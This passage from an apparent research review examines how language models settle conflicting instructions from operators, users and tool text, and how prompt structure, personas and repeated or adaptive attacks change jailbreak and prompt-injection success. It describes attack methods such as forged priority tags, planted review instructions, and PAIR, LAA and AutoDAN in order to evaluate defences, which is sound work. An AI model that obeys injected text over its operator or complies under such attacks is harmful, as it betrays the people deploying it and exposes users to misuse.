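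The test instructions were mostly single lines, while real system messages are usually longer. For 50 of the tool and file scenarios, the researchers put the instructions inside realistic text, including an operator prompt of about 200 words. The operator's share fell from 76 to 46 per cent on gpt-oss-20b and from 85 to 70 per cent on gpt-oss-120b. Ye and colleagues found that text looks less like a system message the further it is from the start of the prompt, which could explain some of the drop. On the Qwen models, the realistic text sometimes raised the operator's share and sometimes lowered it, so a developer should test the full prompt and not only its most important sentence.

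### Conflicts among three sources

Tests on pairs of conflicting instructions cannot show what an agent will do when it receives more than two. For example, the shop, a customer and a review might each ask the bookshop assistant for a different language. The table shows the order in which two imaginary models would favour these sources in ten conversations.

| Order of preference | Model A | Model B |
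|---|---|---|
| Shop, customer, review | 5 | 2 |
| Customer, shop, review | 2 | 5 |
| Review, customer, shop | 3 | 0 |
| Review, shop, customer | 0 | 3 |

In both models, the shop beats the customer in five conversations out of ten, and the shop and the customer each beat the review in seven, so testing the instructions in pairs would give identical results for the two models. But when all three instructions are present, the shop wins five times in Model A and twice in Model B.

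Laddha and colleagues fitted statistical models to conflicts between pairs of sources, then checked how well these predicted conflicts among three and five sources. Accounting for whether each line came before or after the task improved the predictions in all 26 settings. Also giving each source its own strength improved them further for both gpt-oss models and in 10 of 14 Qwen 3.5 settings, but in only 3 of 10 Qwen 3 settings. On Qwen 3, knowing the source therefore seems to add little to the predictions once position is known.

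### Replies that follow neither instruction

All the WhoWins rates so far count only replies that followed exactly one of the competing instructions. This matters most for gpt-oss, which often asks a question instead of acting. Laddha and colleagues also report the share of all usable replies in which the operator's line won, and the other shares below follow from these two figures.

| Model | Operator wins, decided replies | Operator wins, all replies | Later line wins, all replies | No winner |
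|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 76% | 51% | 16% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 63% | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning off | 42% | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 6% | 5% | 79% | 16% |

Both models followed the policy in 35 per cent of replies, so an operator who needs the policy carried out would find gpt-oss-20b no better than Qwen3.5-27B. However, gpt-oss-20b followed the later line in 20 per cent of replies, compared with 50 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B, so an operator worried about planted text would much prefer it. The rate over decided replies suggests an advantage for gpt-oss-20b, but by itself does not show that the advantage comes from following the later line less often.

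How often models seem to flag a conflict also depends on which replies a study includes. Laddha and colleagues' figure of at most 2.92 per cent leaves out replies in which a model asks which instruction to follow, arguably the most useful way to flag a conflict. They also searched for fixed keywords, which could miss unusual phrasing.

Geng and colleagues counted acknowledgements in all replies and found a wider range, from 0.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B to 20.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B. Acknowledging a conflict did not guarantee the right choice. When Llama-3.1-70B did so, it followed the user in 37.7 per cent of replies and the system message in 30.7 per cent. GPT-4o acknowledged the conflict in 144 of 1,200 replies (12 per cent), and only one of those followed the user's constraint alone. About half satisfied neither constraint, so even when GPT-4o didn't follow the user, it often failed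 to follow the system message.

### Declared priority numbers

A developer can also write the ranking into the prompt, as Geng and colleagues did by numbering the constraints. In one WhoWins experiment, the system message says that the instruction with the lower priority number wins, and two user messages with identical labels carry instructions numbered from 1 to 6. In one trial, snake_case had priority 2 and camelCase had priority 5, so the model should have used snake_case. Qwen3-8B used camelCase, which came later.

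The smallest Qwen 3.5 model, with its reasoning off, gave the right winner in 51 per cent of decided replies, no better than the half expected from guessing. The two gpt-oss models reached 92 and 94 per cent. Reasoning helped all but the smallest Qwen models. Qwen3.5-122B rose from 76 to 95 per cent, and Qwen3.5-27B reached 99 per cent of decided replies but only 87 per cent of all usable replies. In every setting, the results rule out the model following even a two-level ranking in 95 per cent of usable replies.

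*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a much longer ranking. In each of its 853 tasks, the instructions inside one message are tagged with priority numbers, with up to 12 levels in the coding tasks and 7 in the rest. A typical coding task has 12 style rules, of which the model should follow six. For example, it might have to follow a priority 2 rule requiring tabs over a priority 9 rule requiring spaces. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 per cent of tasks, followed by GPT-5.4 with 39.4 per cent.

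A reply passes only if it satisfies every winning instruction and any code works, so those scores don't mean that the models chose the wrong instruction in most conflicts. A model that satisfied each of six style rules 90 per cent of the time, independently, would pass about 53 per cent of tasks ($0.9^6$). The scores are therefore not comparable with those from WhoWins, where each task has only two instructions.

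Zhang and colleagues tested whether longer rankings were harder by comparing coding tasks with 6, 8 and 12 levels while keeping the number of winning rules fixed. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points from the easiest version to the hardest. However, the six-level version had no conflicts and the 12-level version had up to 11, so the fall may reflect the number of conflicts or the extra instructions as much as the number of levels.

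More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks from 15.5 to 60.9 per cent, so a large part of its difficulty was in working through the ranking. The numbering of the ranking also affected coding scores. When the top priority was the largest number instead of 1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored about 8 points lower, but Qwen3.5-122B scored 6 points higher.

Slightly changing each number while keeping the order the same switched at least 8 per cent of task results between pass and fail for five of six models. Some of those switches may be ordinary variation between runs, but ideally this change would have no effect.

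Both benchmarks assume that someone trustworthy assigns the numbers. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker could add a high-priority tag to malicious text. As with forged delimiters, the application would have to remove such tags from outside text before adding its own.

### Where to put the policy

Moving the operator's line from first to last, just before the task, raised its share of wins by 20 to 48 percentage points on Qwen 3 and by 12 to 20 on gpt-oss. Even when placed last, the line won a majority in only 3 of 10 Qwen 3 settings. This result and the gains from numbering constraints and from hardening show that changing the prompt can strongly affect which instruction wins.

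Other changes had opposite effects on different models. When Geng and colleagues repeated the writing task in the system message, GPT-4o mini's compliance with the system constraint rose from 43 to 54 per cent, but Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 14 to 5 per cent.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found a similar split with rules that did not conflict. Moving a block of rules from the system message to the user message improved adherence by 6.6 points on Claude Haiku and 5.1 on a Qwen model, but reduced it by 8.7 points on Gemini Flash. A developer who switches models may therefore need to test the placement of rules again. In four of the five models, placement mattered more than format.

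Putting the policy last also has a drawback, because a model that favours late text will favour it whoever wrote it. When the user, tool and note lines conflicted, Qwen 3 followed the later one 69 to 89 per cent of the time. If the bookshop's rule about endings comes last when the conversation starts, it stays last only until the assistant fetches a page of reviews. An instruction planted in those reviews then has the advantage of coming last.

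The application could resend the policy after every tool result, as prompt sandwiching repeats the user's task. That should work best on a model like gpt-oss, where the late developer message won 88 per cent of decided replies and the same text without the role won 54 to 63 per cent. On Qwen3-14B with reasoning on, the late line won about equally often with and without the system role, so repeating the policy would mostly return it to the favoured late position until the next tool result took its place.

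## Whether gains in fixed tests hold for harmful requests and adapting attackers

When Qwen3-8B chose between two spellings of a field name, its safety training favored neither. Most conflicts in WhoWins and *IH-BENCHMARK* are similarly harmless, and the researchers fixed every prompt before testing. A jailbreak request is harmful, so safety training favors refusing it whoever is asking. The attacker can also reword a refused request and try again. A prompt structure that resolves more formatting conflicts correctly could therefore help much more, or much less, against jailbreaks.

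### Harmless conflicts and harmful requests

Refusal training should make models better at resisting conflicting instructions when the request is harmful. If a customer asks the bookshop assistant how a novel ends, only the system message forbids the answer, but if the customer asks how to build a weapon, the model should refuse even without a system message. Ye and colleagues reported attack success rates of at most 4 per cent for plain harmful requests and familiar jailbreaks. Rates that low leave a better prompt structure little room to reduce them, so any benefit would appear only under stronger attacks.

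Refusal training may fail under such attacks for reasons unrelated to which message takes priority. A prompt can suppress refusals without contradicting any other message, so marking the system message more clearly may not help.

Kariyappa and Suh came closest to measuring the same prompt change on both simple-rule and safety conflicts. The general warning that helped on simple rules could make Claude Sonnet 4.6 do worse on safety conflicts, though at least some of those safety tests involved secrets in the system message rather than requests for dangerous knowledge. By contrast, training GPT-5-Mini on harmless conflicts also reduced its unsafe replies when the system message contained a safety policy.

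Resistance to prompt injection does not appear to guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests from its user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

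OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra a score of 99.99 per cent on tests in which users try to override higher-ranked instructions. On a set of cyberattack jailbreaks, OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on hierarchy tests and still fail to refuse a noticeable share of jailbreaks. The gap between Astra's two scores does not show that harmful conflicts are harder in general, because these jailbreaks may have been harder than the override tests.

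### The same attack under different system prompts

An ordinary change to the system prompt can also unintentionally affect whether jailbreaks succeed. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on seven open models from 2023 and 2024 by changing only the system prompt.

The researchers used three methods to disguise 50 harmful requests. In PAIR, a second language model revises the request after seeing the target model's answers. LAA searches for effective text using the probabilities the target assigns to its next tokens. AutoDAN evolves prompts written by people, using full access to the target. The researchers prepared each attack against a model in its default state, then reused the same text with five system prompts that gave the model a personality. GPT-4 scored the replies, and only those with the top score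 of ten counted as successes. Its verdict matched the majority of three human experts on 92 of 100 checked replies.

Without an attack, no model complied with a harmful request under any of the system prompts. The table shows success rates in per cent for some combinations of model and attack.

| Model and attack | Default | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
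| Llama-2-7B, LAA | 2 | 14 | 58 | 16 | 10 | 44 |
| Llama-2-13B, LAA | 14 | 38 | 14 | 18 | 6 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LAA | 90 | 82 | 86 | 38 | 52 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN | 54 | 58 | 42 | 36 | 2 | 48 |
| Vicuna-7B, LAA | 96 | 98 | 94 | 96 | 96 | 96 |

The conscientious personality tells the model to be cautious and consider the consequences of its actions, but it produced the largest increase of any personality, 56 points for LAA on Llama-2-7B. On the same model, it made no difference to AutoDAN.

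At least one of the five personalities raised the success rate above the default in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if the default were no different from the personalities, at least one of the five would exceed it about five times in six, or in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations, ignoring ties. The increase was at least ten percentage points in only seven combinations, and in three it was just one more successful request.

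But chance cannot explain the largest changes. On Llama-2-7B, the conscientious personality raised LAA's successes from one to 29 out of 50 requests. On the full set of 520 requests from which those 50 came, the success rate rose from 1.5 to 53.9 per cent. Yet the same model resisted LAA every time on two other collections of harmful requests, whatever its personality. Park and colleagues scored those replies with a keyword search that tended to overcount successes, so strict scoring does not explain the zeros. The personality's effect must depend heavily on the requests or on the attack text produced for them.

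Everyday job descriptions had similar effects. The researchers took 15 role prompts from a public collection and repeated LAA on two models. On Llama-2-13B, the success rate ranged from 4 per cent for a performance engineer to 64 per cent for a philosophy tutor, compared with 14 per cent by default. On Llama-2-7B, all 15 roles raised the rate, from 2 per cent to between 10 and 86 per cent. All five personalities had also raised it, so part of the effect on that model may come from having a system prompt of this length, whatever its content. The philosophy tutor was the most vulnerable role on the larger model but had the fourth-lowest rate on the smaller one.

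Both the meaning and the wording of the personality prompts affected success rates. Across ten paraphrases of each prompt, the five personalities ranked in the same order on Llama-2-13B, but their average success rates were 6 to 17 percentage points higher than with the original wording. The original agreeable prompt had seemed protective because it lowered the rate from 14 to 6 per cent, but its paraphrases averaged 18.4 per cent.

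Park and colleagues also trained a probe to predict success from the model's activations just before it replied. The probe reached an AUROC of about 0.97, and system prompts with higher average probe scores had higher success rates. An ordinary prompt may therefore move a model closer to or further from refusing without creating a conflict over which instruction has priority, although the probe results do not show that this movement causes the change in success rates.

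These experiments changed what the system prompt instructed the model to be, so they don't measure the effect of delimiters or message roles. They still matter to developers who restructure prompts, because changes with no apparent connection to safety can alter how often a jailbreak works. The models are old, and several were jailbroken by more than 90 per cent of LAA attacks by default, so the size of the effect on current models is uncertain.

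### Comparing two structures on the same requests

In a test of 50 requests, one extra success raises the attack's success rate by two percentage points. Suppose a developer tries the same attack on all 313 requests in the larger StrongREJECT set, under both an old prompt structure and a new one. The attack succeeds 60 times under the old structure (19.2 per cent) and 45 times under the new one (14.4 per cent).

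| | Succeeds under new structure | Fails under new structure |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds under old structure | 30 | 30 |
| Fails under old structure | 15 | 238 |

The 268 requests with the same result under both structures say nothing about which is better. Of the other 45, the attack succeeded only under the old structure in 30 cases and only under the new one in 15. If the two structures were equally good, each of these 45 requests would be as likely to favour one as the other. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

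$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{15}\binom{45}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{45} \approx 0.04$$

This is fairly good evidence that the new structure helps against this attack. The size of the improvement is much less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 9 percentage points.

The calculation requires the result for each request, which papers often omit. The totals alone aren't enough, because they would also be 60 and 45 if 50 attacks had succeeded only under the old structure and 35 only under the new, but the paired p-value would then be about 0.13. Treating the two runs as separate groups of requests would give a p-value of about 0.11.

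Trying many structures and reporting the best would also make a false positive more likely. In ten independent comparisons with no real difference, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.04 or lower can be as high as about one in three. Even a sound result would apply only to one attack on one model, with one attempt per request.

### Attackers who try again

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

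$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attack that works 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A prompt structure that halves the rate to 2.5 per cent still leaves a 40 per cent chance. The attacker then needs about twice as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps the defender if attempts are slow or expensive, but matters little if a script can make thousands.

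Real attempts are not independent. The table compares the formula with results for an older model on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Attempts | Formula, 5% per attempt | Formula, 2.5% per attempt | Measured, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 33.6% |
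| 100 | 99% | 92% | 63% |

An attack with a 4.7 per cent success rate on the first attempt should, according to the formula, reach about 99 per cent within 100 attempts. The measured rate was much lower, probably because some scenarios were easy to attack and others were almost impossible. When scenarios differ in this way, the average success rate is always lower than the formula predicts, as long as the attacker learns nothing between attempts.

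Whether a gain holds over repeated attempts depends on how the defence produces it. Suppose an attack works half the time in one-tenth of scenarios and never in the rest, for an average success rate of 5 per cent. After 20 attempts, it will have succeeded in almost exactly 10 per cent of scenarios. One defence might make half of the vulnerable scenarios safe, which would halve both the single-attempt rate and the rate after 20 attempts. Another might lower the success rate in every vulnerable scenario from 50 to 25 per cent. This would also halve the single-attempt rate, but after 20 attempts the attack would still have succeeded in nearly 10 per cent of scenarios. A test of prompt structure should therefore report results for several numbers of attempts.

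### Persistence and adaptation

Companies now publish figures of this kind for prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates for Opus 5 of 0.2 per cent with one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15, compared with 0.5 and 5.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. OpenAI reports that 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's public contests had a success rate within 15 attempts of 8.5 per cent against GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards enabled and 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

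Opus 5's rate of 2.0 per cent and Astra's rate of 8.5 per cent are not a reliable measure of their relative security, because the attacks or test conditions probably differed. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0 per cent in the comparison that includes Opus 5, but 27.0 per cent in the one that includes Astra.

These tests measure resistance to repeated attempts more than resistance to attackers who adapt. Gray Swan had collected the attacks in OpenAI's test by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so nobody had revised them after seeing Astra refuse. A low attack success rate means that 15 ready-made attempts seldom succeed, but an attacker who studies the model may do better.

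Small or easy test sets can also produce no successful attacks even when a model is vulnerable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. If the true success rate were 2 per cent in each scenario, a test of this size would still find no successes about 7 per cent of the time. The test also did not measure resistance to attacks outside the set.

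OpenAI ran both fixed and adaptive jailbreak tests on Astra without its production classifiers. Language models wrote the fixed prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which partly explains why those models did worse on them. A new model can therefore look much improved only because the test targets its predecessors' known weaknesses. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker whose output it had not used in training.

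In the adaptive test, attackers adjusted their approach to the model's answers over several turns. The model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those in its training. This is better evidence than a fixed test provides, although OpenAI derived the attackers from its own exercises and outsiders may find other approaches. The test also compares models, so it does not show how much a different prompt structure would help.

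Independent research gives good reason to doubt fixed tests of defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of 12 published defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. If adding delimiters halves the success rate of existing attack prompts, the developer should expect some of that gain to disappear once attackers know about the delimiters.

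Fixed tests can still find weak models cheaply. The AI Security Leaderboard by Timm and colleagues excludes any method that revises an attack against a live target, but random combinations of known techniques still produced a jailbreak that worked on more than 75 per cent of requests in at least one domain. This cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Gemini, 18 of the 1,000 random combinations passed the 75 per cent threshold, compared with 231 of the 500 that experts put together.

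Random and expert attacks tended to succeed against Grok and Gemini in the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten combinations of model and domain. A fixed test may therefore identify which domains need attention while greatly underestimating how easily a skilled person could exploit them. The experts also did not adapt their attacks to each model's replies, so an attacker who did might succeed more often. Timm and colleagues caution that passing their test, as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did, does not guarantee security.

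The cost of finding a jailbreak is also a useful measure of how much prompt structure helps. If a clearer prompt doubled that cost from $58 to $116, it would have a real effect but would stop few serious attackers.

### Enforcing separation outside the model's text

An attacker who can keep trying may eventually find text that the model misjudges. Some researchers therefore argue that ordinary software, not the model, should enforce the separation between instructions and data. CaMeL, a 2025 design for agents that use tools, takes this approach.

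CaMeL divides the work between two models. The first receives the user's request but no outside text and writes a plan as a short program. The second reads the outside text but cannot call any tools. Separate software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before allowing a tool call.

Suppose a customer asks the bookshop assistant to summarise some reviews and email her the summary. The first model writes the plan before the assistant opens any reviews. An instruction planted in a review, such as one to send her address to a stranger, could end up in the summary, but it can't add another email to the plan. Rewording the instruction would not help the attacker, as long as the software and its policy have no flaws.

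Microsoft takes a similar approach with FIDES. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, FIDES prevents indirect prompt injection deterministically through information flow control, which restricts where data from a given source may go. Leong's outside check on agents' memories has the same advantage, because no wording can turn an unsigned record into a signed one.

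This protection makes some legitimate tasks harder or impossible. If the customer asks the assistant to read a letter from the shop and follow its instructions, the right steps depend on text withheld from the planning model. The system must refuse, ask her to approve each step or relax its policy. Any comparison with prompt structure should therefore count completed tasks as well as blocked attacks. The separation also protects the system's actions better than its written output, so a false review can still make the summary misleading.

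None of these defenses stops a user who is the attacker. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, even when the user is asking for forbidden information. Such an attack may include no outside text to isolate, and the model's reply can cause harm without a tool call.

Software outside the model can still help, but it has to assess content instead of tracking its source. OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers, some of which use the model's activations, and with later detection of misuse. Timm and colleagues recommend independent input and output filters and monitoring of the model's reasoning, alongside a stronger instruction hierarchy.

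A classifier gives attackers a second obstacle, although they can adapt to it as they can to a prompt. If an attack gets past the model 5 per cent of the time and an independent classifier catches nine in ten of those successes, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts falls from 64 to about 10 per cent. The benefit will be smaller if the same wording tends to get past both. A company can also limit the number of attempts. At 5 per cent per attempt, suspending an account after three attempts would leave the attacker a 14 per cent chance of success, unless they can easily open another account.
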